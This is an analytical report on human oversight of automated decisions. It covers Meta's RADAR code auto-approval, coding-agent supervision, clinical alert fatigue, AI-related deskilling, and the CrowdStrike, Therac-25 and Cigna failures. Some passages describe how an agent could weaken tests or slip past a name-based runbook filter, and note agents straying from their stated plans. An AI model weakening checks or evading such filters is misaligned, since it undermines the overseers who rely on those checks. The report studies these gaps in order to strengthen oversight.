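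A percentile threshold such as "the safest 50%" fixes the share of changes that qualify, but not how risky they are. If agents start to write riskier code, the safest half may become riskier too. A company that wants to limit harm therefore has to check regularly how many incidents the qualifying changes cause.

Adams and colleagues don't report how often the language model is wrong when its confidence is 8, so readers can't tell whether 8 is a strict limit. One part of Meta effectively bypasses the risk score for automated changes and relies on the language model instead. In *Beyond Code Generation*, Bhati (2026) asks what independent evidence remains when one model writes a change and another approves it. Two models with similar training may overlook the same fault. Tests supply some independent evidence if nobody has weakened them.

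### Who may change the tests

Meta excludes runbooks with certain words in their names, including "test", so that automation doesn't alter test infrastructure without human oversight. This is sensible because a test may catch a faulty change to a product, but deleting a check from a test makes later faults harder to find.

Filtering runbooks by name is a crude way to enforce the rule, however. A runbook called "repair broken checks" would pass the filter, and RADAR's language model treats added and updated tests as signs of safety. Meta could instead check which files a change edits.

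*A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) describes software that highlights the parts of a risky change that a reviewer should inspect. In 54% of cases, its top two passages covered the lines that had caused an incident, and reviewers had to read only 26% of the edited lines. The software uses 16 patterns to identify test files and then ignores them, because edits to tests are rarely the root cause of an incident. It therefore won't alert a reviewer to a weakened test. But the same patterns could be used to send every change that edits a test file to a person for review.

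### Why the low incident rate does not settle the question

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes, at up to 25,000 a day, and accepted 331,720 of them. The changes it accepted had a third of the reversal rate and a fiftieth of the incident rate of other changes. These differences are too large to be due to chance. But RADAR selects changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble, so the differences don't show that skipping human review is safe.

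In the figures from Abreu and colleagues, the safest half of changes had about one-eighth as many incidents as the riskier half, although people reviewed both. RADAR often accepts only the safest 5% or 20%, and then rejects any change that the language model flags as risky. These filters could plausibly account for the rest of the fifty-fold gap, even if human review prevented many incidents.

Mockus and colleagues found that changes with more reviewers were more likely to cause incidents, because engineers ask for more reviews when they are worried. Taken literally, their model implied that developers should get fewer reviews. They warn against reading such data as cause and effect, and Meta avoids deploying models that seem to support that conclusion. Comparing RADAR's changes with those that people reviewed has the same weakness.

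The ratios are also based on all the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 it didn't accept. If all the reversals and incidents came from the changes it accepted, its reversal rate would be about 1/2 that of other changes instead of 1/3, and its incident rate would be about 1/31 instead of 1/50.

Meta has more direct evidence about human review. Experts examined every incident that a RADAR change had caused and, according to a footnote, concluded that a human reviewer would not have detected any of them. If RADAR changes caused incidents at a fiftieth of Meta's usual rate of two per thousand changes, there would have been about 21 incidents. The experts' conclusion is more convincing because they already knew about the faults, and people who know about a fault tend to find it obvious. But the experts worked for the company that built the system, and they didn't examine the lesser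 faults that a reviewer might have caught.

The evidence on speed is easier to accept. Adams and colleagues report a 35% fall in the median time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review. They also report that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. They may mean that changes with human review took more than four times as long.

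### A comparison that would test it

Meta could find out by randomly choosing which RADAR-approved changes a person must also review. It would then count the incidents and reversals in each group, keeping any changes that reviewers rejected or improved in the reviewed group. Meta has run this kind of experiment on reviews before, when Paraspatki and colleagues randomly assigned extra reviewers to risky changes.

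The trial would have to be large. Suppose four in 100,000 approved changes cause an incident with human review and eight in 100,000 without it. By the formula used earlier for Meta's reviewer trial, each group would need about 588,000 changes. RADAR could approve that many in about 11 weeks at its peak pace, but human review of one group would take 98,000 hours at ten minutes per change.

Reversals are more common than incidents, so tracking them would give an answer sooner. If human review cut the reversal rate from 1% to 0.8%, about 35,000 changes in each group would be enough to show it, which would take 5,800 hours of reviewing. Many reversals involve less serious faults than incidents do, so a lower reversal rate wouldn't rule out a rise in rare disasters.

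Meta could also get a rough answer from its existing records. When it relaxed RADAR's threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, changes between those limits could skip the human review they had previously needed. Meta could compare the incident rates for these changes before and after the switch. Adams and colleagues conclude that the looser threshold did not make the system less safe, but they publish only overall ratios, without separate figures for this group or for the earlier period.

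Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* comes closer to a fair comparison, on a much smaller scale. Vercel, which hosts websites, uses a language model to label changes as low or high risk, and developers can merge low-risk ones without review. Vercel had to reverse none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and two of the 513 that people reviewed. Both groups were labelled low risk, but developers chose whether to ask for a review, and they may have asked when they were unsure. The numbers are also too small to detect much. If the true reversal rate were two in 513 for both groups, the 671 unreviewed changes would still have a 7% chance of showing no reversals.

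Vercel spent about three weeks comparing the labels with its own judgement before they had any effect. It also decided in advance to stop the rollout if reversals rose above 5.1%, three times the usual rate. Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, plans a similar silent trial of a model that would replace its freezes during live events. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports that the model caught 79% of risky changes in past data. People still review every change during a silent trial, so it can show how many risky ones the model would have let in.

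Vercel's account also shows that human review can fail. More than half of the company's reviews had produced no comments. The only change that caused an incident during the trial had a high-risk label, and a person had reviewed and approved it.

### Interrupting doctors about every possible problem

When a doctor prescribes a drug that may interact badly with another, hospital software often shows an alert. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert, so a person makes every flagged decision.

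Doctors override most drug-drug interaction alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and found an average override rate of 79.8%, with single studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. As with approval prompts for coding agents, the rate alone doesn't show whether people are paying attention.

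A doctor who overrides an alert may still follow its advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. In 60% of the overrides, they gave as their reason that they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose "as recommended". *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* also notes that a doctor may override an alert and then stop one of the drugs or order a heart test because of it. Some doctors, though, may pick "will monitor" because it is the quickest way to close the window.

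Experts who review overrides afterwards reach very different estimates of how many were right, either because they disagree or because they study very different alerts. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. An earlier review of 23 studies, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found a similar spread for drug interaction alerts, but overrides of allergy alerts were appropriate at least 63% of the time. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found that 68% of a sample of overrides in American primary care between 2009 and 2011 were appropriate. That sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, so it may not represent other clinicians.

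Intensive care staff can be right in most of their overrides and still fail to act on most of the alerts that deserve action. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that staff override about 90% of interaction alerts and that 84% of these overrides seem appropriate. At those rates, out of 1,000 alerts, staff would accept 100, rightly override 756 and wrongly override 144. Even if all 100 acceptances were right, staff would have acted on only 41% of the 244 alerts that deserved it.

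### What happens as alerts pile up

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary-care clinicians in New York between 2010 and 2013. The clinicians received over 300,000 drug alerts and accepted less than 1% of them, so the acceptance rate had little room to fall as alerts increased. They also received 1.3 million reminders about care such as vaccinations, and with each extra reminder per visit, they became 30% less likely to accept any given one.

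At that rate, extra reminders soon do more harm than good. Suppose clinicians accept 40% of reminders when they get one per visit:

| Reminders per visit | Share accepted | Reminders accepted in 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40 |
| 2 | 28% | 56 |
| 3 | 20% | 59 |
| 4 | 14% | 55 |
| 6 | 7% | 40 |

Clinicians shown six reminders per visit would accept no more in total than if they were shown one. The median in the study was 3.2 per visit, close to the point where adding more stops helping. These estimates assume that the extra reminders caused acceptance to fall. Clinicians who got more reminders may also have had sicker patients or less useful reminders, in which case the table would understate the benefit of adding reminders.

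The study only partly supports Turan's model, in which reviewers tire. Clinicians with more patients or more visits were no less likely to accept reminders, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months. But acceptance fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Clinicians seem to have responded to how crowded and uninformative the reminders were rather than to how long they had worked that day.

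Other research conflicts with this, so hospitals can't assume that fewer alerts will always get more attention. Ancker and colleagues cite a review that found no link across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden. They also cite a study in which the response rate to one kind of alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

### What happened when hospitals cut alerts

*Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* summarises the best evidence, a recent trial with 9,887 patients in several intensive-care units. The units switched to showing only alerts about highly relevant interactions. The number of high-risk drug combinations that patients received fell by 12–14%. Patients also spent less time in intensive care, and staff properly monitored more of the risky combinations they used.

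This is better evidence than a fall in the override rate, which a hospital could achieve just by removing the alerts that doctors override. However, the main result covers only combinations that experts had classed as high-risk. If they had wrongly classed a dangerous combination as minor, staff would have lost the alert and the trial's main measure would have missed the harm. A test selector's records can likewise miss the faults that a wrongly skipped test would have caught.

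*Making Healthcare Safer IV*, an American evidence review, also links targeted alerts to fewer medication errors and less harm from drugs, and rates this evidence moderately strong. There is less evidence about interaction alerts. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* calls their effect on patients unproven, and only five of the 44 studies in the review by O'Sullivan and colleagues measured clinical outcomes.

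Some alerts malfunction and need repair. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that appeared when doctors started checking a patient's home medicines before the pharmacist had finished. Another fired by accident when staff from outside the hospital's wards opened a patient's record. Doctors can't fix such alerts by paying closer attention to them or by dismissing them, so somebody has to monitor the rules that produce them.

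### Controls that work in both settings

Both kinds of system need limits on volume, but for different reasons. Meta's daily caps limit the damage a faulty runbook can do before somebody notices. If noticing takes three days, a runbook capped at 10 changes a day can make at most 30 bad changes, while one capped at 2,000 can make 6,000. In hospitals, the limit protects people's attention, and the results from Ancker and colleagues suggest removing repeated alerts first. RADAR could also use a limit that protects attention, because every change it rejects adds to somebody's queue.

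A delay gives people a chance to correct a decision before it does harm. A doctor who has overridden a drug interaction alert can still order a test before the interaction becomes dangerous. RADAR's delay helps only if somebody looks at the waiting changes, and Adams and colleagues don't report how long the delay lasts or how often people reject a change during it. At thousands of changes a day, a company would do better to use the time to run extra automated tests than to rely on a person noticing a problem.

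Code changes are easier to reverse than medical treatment. Developers can undo a change, and Meta can pause a whole source of changes after an incident, whereas a doctor can stop a drug but can't take back doses already given. Some software faults are also permanent, such as a leak of private data, so companies should not rely on the risk score alone to decide whether code that could cause them skips review. Vercel always sends changes to certain protected files to a person, regardless of its model's output.

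Someone has to choose the thresholds and be accountable for them. To choose thresholds for Meta's code freezes, quality engineers, software engineers and managers compared the share of changes they would block with the share of incidents they would catch. Each part of Meta can now set its own thresholds for RADAR, which lets a team with critical code be stricter but also lets a team with a long queue be more lenient. Adams and colleagues don't say who has to approve a looser setting.

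Someone also needs to be responsible for exceptions. During a three-day freeze in July 2023, Meta's model blocked 26% of changes. Their authors got a third of these in anyway by choosing a reason from an approved list, according to Mockus and colleagues. Another 1% of all changes went to someone for approval, and fewer than a third of these requests succeeded. Meta had no incidents in those three days, so the exceptions may have been reasonable. But whoever writes the list of approved reasons controls more of what gets in than the people who judge the requests.

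## Reports from practitioners and accident inquiries

Meta's counts of changes that skip human review don't show how developers check the rest. In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents at work about how they supervise the agents, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience, and twelve worked at Microsoft, the researchers' employer.

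### How developers supervise coding agents

The developers began supervising the agent before it did anything. They set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete, and then worked out a plan with it, sometimes writing the hardest piece of code themselves. They could follow the agent's actions and explanations while it worked, but most rarely did. They said the most about reviewing the finished code.

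They seldom watched the agent work, probably because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. Some who noticed an agent going wrong found that correcting it midway was unreliable. One of them would instead stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start over.

Reviewing code someone else had written was slow. One developer spent a lot of time working out how a program worked to make a change as small as a font size. Each correction also required another full review, because the coding agent might have altered other parts of the code. If each review takes ten minutes and the agent needs three corrections, the developer reviews the change four times, which takes 40 minutes.

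How closely developers read the code depended on the job. One developer approved every line that would join a larger system, because colleagues relied on that developer to know how it worked. Others let agents run freely on prototypes.

Many developers took shortcuts, skimming summaries and trusting the agent most in areas they knew least about. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. Another gave two agents the same task and felt safer when their answers agreed, although similar models can make the same mistake.

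They also read the agent's plan instead of the code, treating the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. But a plan describes the intended work, and one developer said that agents sometimes go off on a tangent. People who control a test selector by setting its rules face the same risk, because a programming error can keep the selector from following those rules, as in the fictional example from Strandberg and colleagues.

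Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more output than anyone can read, not as laziness. Their interviews, like those with staff at Westermo, can show that a habit exists but not how common it is or how many faults it lets through. Developers who now give agents longer tasks may also watch them differently.

### Passing tests as proof of correct code

Several developers took passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct. One explained that test results are easier to review than code. Another said that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to read the code. Several added that this works only if the tests are good.

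It also depends on which tests ran. Suppose agents submit 1,000 changes, of which 100 contain a fault, and the full set of tests would catch 80 of those:

| Tests that ran | Faulty changes caught | Faulty changes that pass | Share of passing changes with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 80 | 20 | 2.2% |
| A selection that catches 95% of what the full set would | 76 | 24 | 2.6% |
| A selection that catches 25% of what the full set would | 20 | 80 | 8.2% |

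Without any tests, 10% of the changes would have a fault. A pass from the good selector is therefore almost as informative as a pass from the full set, but a pass from the poor one is very little evidence that a change is free of faults. The developer sees the same green tick in all three cases. The last row is plausible, because T-Technologies' selector caught only 26% of failing tests with its everyday budget of 50 tests.

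A developer who treats a pass as proof has delegated the decision to both the tests and the software that chose them. The company could show how many tests ran, the total available, and what share of failures the selector has recently caught. It should also select tests again after each of the agent's corrections, since a correction may touch files that the first selection didn't cover.

### What developers worry about

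*Hedwig* (2026), a paper on adjusting how much coding agents may do unsupervised, includes a survey of 21 experienced users, 20 of whom had programmed for at least eight years. Their most common worry, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review. Twelve worried about losing their understanding of the code, and ten about security holes.

Even so, few wanted to review everything. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at important milestones, and two preferred it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

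Only 21 people answered, and 13 of them worried about subtle bugs. Even if the sample were random, the share of all such developers who have this worry could be anywhere from 38% to 82%. The answers also describe worries and preferences, so they don't measure how many hours developers spend reviewing or how many bugs they miss.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand work to an agent practise it less, so they gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge the agent's output. They also lose track of what is happening, because they approve steps instead of carrying them out. As the agent improves, they intervene less often and are less prepared when they have to. Bainbridge described this problem in industrial automation in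 1983.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers often treat users' approval as a sign of success when they train or evaluate an AI system. A tired user approves whatever reads smoothly, so training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make the next user even less attentive. Test selectors are less exposed to this because most learn from test results, but the software in the Volkswagen proposal learns from a manager's choices.

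Experiments on complacency support the claim that people check reliable automation less. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite self-reports and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Their evidence on coding agents includes an interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which Passi also co-wrote. They present the feedback loop as a possibility and have not measured it.

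They propose a long list of remedies, some of which appear in earlier experiments, such as planted errors and recording one's own answer first. Others concern how employers organise the work:

- People regularly do the underlying task without AI, to keep their skills.
- They rotate between tasks, take enforced breaks and share long jobs in shifts.
- The software adds deliberate friction at important moments, for instance by asking what assumption an approval rests on.
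- Employers drop output targets that discourage scrutiny, and don't let people approve work from which they benefit.
- Employers watch for signs that review has become a formality, such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same.

Some of these conflict when there is little to review. If four engineers at the online shop take turns reading the monthly escape report, each reads it only three times a year and may never learn what a normal month looks like. Friction also takes more time as volume grows. Thirty extra seconds on each of the shop's 1,000 daily changes would add up to more than eight hours a day, but a few minutes on each edit to the selector's rules would take almost no time overall. The shop could provide practice with little effort by having an engineer choose tests by hand for one change a month, then running all 10,000 to see whether the engineer's choices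 or the selector's had caught more.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. The researchers reply that agents act, whereas search engines return results for users to evaluate, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The researchers agree that better tools are necessary, but argue that explanations rely on people's judgement, which is itself wearing away, and that no interface can fix an employer's schedules or targets. The third is that well-aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people want, will make oversight unnecessary. The researchers call this an assumption about future systems and point out that safety rules require oversight now.

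They don't fully answer a fourth objection, which Anthropic's experiment raises. A separate automated checker may already judge single actions better than a person does, even if the agent it checks is far from perfectly aligned. Mitchell and colleagues want automated checks to supplement human review, mainly for properties that need no judgement. But Anthropic's classifier outperformed people by so much that even expensive training and rotation might not close the gap.

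### Colonoscopies without AI after AI came into use

The most direct evidence of skill loss comes from a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. The centres had introduced software that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The researchers compared colonoscopies the doctors did without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

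The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The difference is 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

Chance probably doesn't explain the fall, but other causes are possible because nobody assigned patients or periods at random. Detection may already have been falling, or the season may have mattered. The patients may also have differed. Once the software was available, doctors may have used it on those most likely to have adenomas, leaving fewer to find among the rest. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but they could adjust only for those they had recorded.

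Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over years. The doctors may instead have grown used to the software pointing things out and looked less carefully without it. If so, they might recover quickly once they worked unaided again, and the remedy would differ from the one for lost expertise.

*Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct study of the question in medicine. A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, also calls the evidence scarce. Beginners may even benefit from training with AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, but the study followed only six doctors.

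A fall in unaided skill matters most when people have to take over. If the shop switches off its selector, machines can run every test, so nobody needs to remember how to choose 1,000 out of 10,000. But engineers still need to work out what a failing test means and whether a set of rules is sensible, and they could lose that skill if software does all the diagnosis for several years.

### What accident inquiries leave out

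Accident inquiries can explain in detail how safeguards failed together, which few experiments can do. They can't show how often such safeguards fail, because they cover only failures. Suppose twelve inquiries into software outages find that ten of the companies had relied on an automated check alone. That could mean the practice is dangerous, or just that most companies follow it. Telling which would require knowing how common the practice is among companies that had no outage.

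Investigators also know the outcome, so warnings look clearer to them than they did to the people involved. A company that investigates itself has further reasons to prefer some explanations, and journalists choose cases that will interest readers. The following three cases therefore show what can go wrong but provide little evidence of how likely it is.

### CrowdStrike

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update that crashed more than eight million Windows computers, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then the affected machines were restarting repeatedly.

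CrowdStrike's program on each computer looks for signs of an attack, using patterns that the company regularly updates. As CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains, patterns of one new type could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier patterns accepted any value for the 21st, so the program never tried to read it. One of the July patterns required a specific value for the 21st, so the program tried to read an item that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

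An automated validator had approved the pattern because it was also written for 21 items. CrowdStrike had also run 12 automated test cases for the new type, but all of them accepted any value in the 21st place, so more tests like these would not have helped.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives three reasons for releasing the July patterns: the testing of the new type in March, trust in the validator's checks, and four earlier successful releases. Even if those releases had been independent trials, four successes in a row would rule out only failure rates above 53% with 95% confidence. They were weaker evidence than that because none of them used the 21st item, so any number of similar releases would also have succeeded.

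CrowdStrike had in effect been selecting tests. It stress-tested one example of each new type of pattern, then skipped that test for later patterns of the same type. It released new versions of the program in stages, starting with its own staff, and let customers stay one or two versions behind. Patterns skipped these stages because CrowdStrike treated them as configuration data rather than code. Companies that let AI agents edit CI configuration files more freely than code make a similar distinction.

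CrowdStrike released only six patterns of this type in four and a half months, few enough for somebody to have tried each one on a real computer, so volume doesn't explain the missing test. The design was at fault, because the validator was built on the same mistaken assumption it was supposed to catch. Incentives may have mattered too, since these updates were meant to respond quickly to new attacks. But CrowdStrike's six findings cover only the software, its testing and its release, not who had accepted the risk of sending patterns to everyone at once.

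Afterwards the company made the program check that an item exists before reading it, and began testing every new pattern, including those of a type that had already passed. Its tests now use specific values in every field. The company releases new patterns first to a small group of computers and then to larger groups, waiting at each stage to look for crashes, and customers can choose when to receive them. If the first group had held 1% of the machines and the crashes had stopped the release, about 80,000 computers would have failed instead of eight million. Staged release limits the damage from mistakes that nobody thought to test for, so it complements test selection. It works less well for faults that take weeks to appear.

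### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation machine that Strandberg and colleagues mention, overdosed six patients between 1985 and 1987, and several of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who published an investigation in 1993, explain that operators disregarded the machine's frequent error messages because, in their experience, the messages had not meant harm to patients. After many of these messages, an operator could also resume treatment by pressing a single key.

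At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in 1986, a radiation therapy machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". The manual didn't explain what the number meant for the patient, and the screen indicated that the machine had delivered too little radiation. The operator pressed the key to continue, and the patient received a second overdose.

Operators had seen so many messages that they had learned to carry on, but even a more attentive operator would have seen a reading that suggested an underdose. The design was again the main cause. The machine reported trivial and deadly faults in much the same way and made both easy to dismiss. The manufacturer had also removed the hardware safeguards that blocked dangerous doses in an earlier model and relied on software instead.

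A company can make the same mistake with a selector's alerts. If a warning that recall has dropped sharply looks like the daily notice that a test machine is busy, engineers will probably dismiss both. The recall alert should describe what happened, and the system should run all the tests until someone has dealt with the problem.

### Cigna

In 2023 the American investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that the health insurer Cigna used a process called PxDx to refuse payment for tests and treatments. Software checked each procedure against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for it. If the patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list, the claim went to one of the company's doctors, who signed refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor said that refusing 50 claims took ten seconds.

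Internal records showed that doctors refused over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Ten minutes per claim would have taken 50,000 hours, the work of about 144 full-time doctors over those two months, so the staff that the process required could not have reviewed the claims properly.

But Cigna, like test engineers, had a safe alternative to review, which was to pay the claim. Former executives said that a full review could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the claims, so paying smaller claims had been cheaper than reviewing them. PxDx made refusing claims cheap too. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it estimated that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. The large number of refusals therefore resulted partly from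 a policy, which incentives explain better than the volume of claims does.

The design made mistakes hard to detect. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so even if every appeal had succeeded, the company would have learned nothing about the other 95%. One patient, himself a doctor, persisted, and seven months after his $350 blood test an outside reviewer ruled that it had been necessary. Cigna could have measured its errors by having doctors read the full files for a random sample of refusals. ProPublica's figures show that the review was a formality, but not how many refusals were wrong.

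Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how fast they cleared these cases. Mitchell and colleagues propose measuring review times to detect careless review, but warn that employers could use the same data to judge performance. In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024), Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, said her bosses threatened in 2020 to fire her if she didn't work faster. She had been catching errors in patients' files, including wrong names and wrong body parts, and a reviewer in her position would gain little from training in automation bias.

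Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors refused claims without examining them, but declined to give ProPublica further details. Cigna (2023) describes PxDx as a way to speed up payments to doctors for a small number of relatively cheap procedures. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* quotes a statement in which the company adds that the review takes place after treatment, that most patients pay nothing extra even when Cigna refuses a claim, and that PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm".

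Some of this fairly corrects the idea that PxDx stopped people from getting care. Whether a list of matching codes counts as an algorithm matters less, because a doctor who signs its results without reading them adds no oversight either way. Faster payment of approved claims doesn't explain why refusals took 1.2 seconds.

The courts have not settled the dispute. Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, alleging that it had broken a state requirement to examine claims individually. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the suit go ahead and dismissed the claims for denied benefits, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). The judge also agreed with Cigna that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, as InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge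 gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports.

By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers were questioning its staff for this case and a similar one in Connecticut. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed that the plaintiffs ask by 29 October 2026 to represent a wider class of patients, with Cigna's reply due in January 2027. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027.
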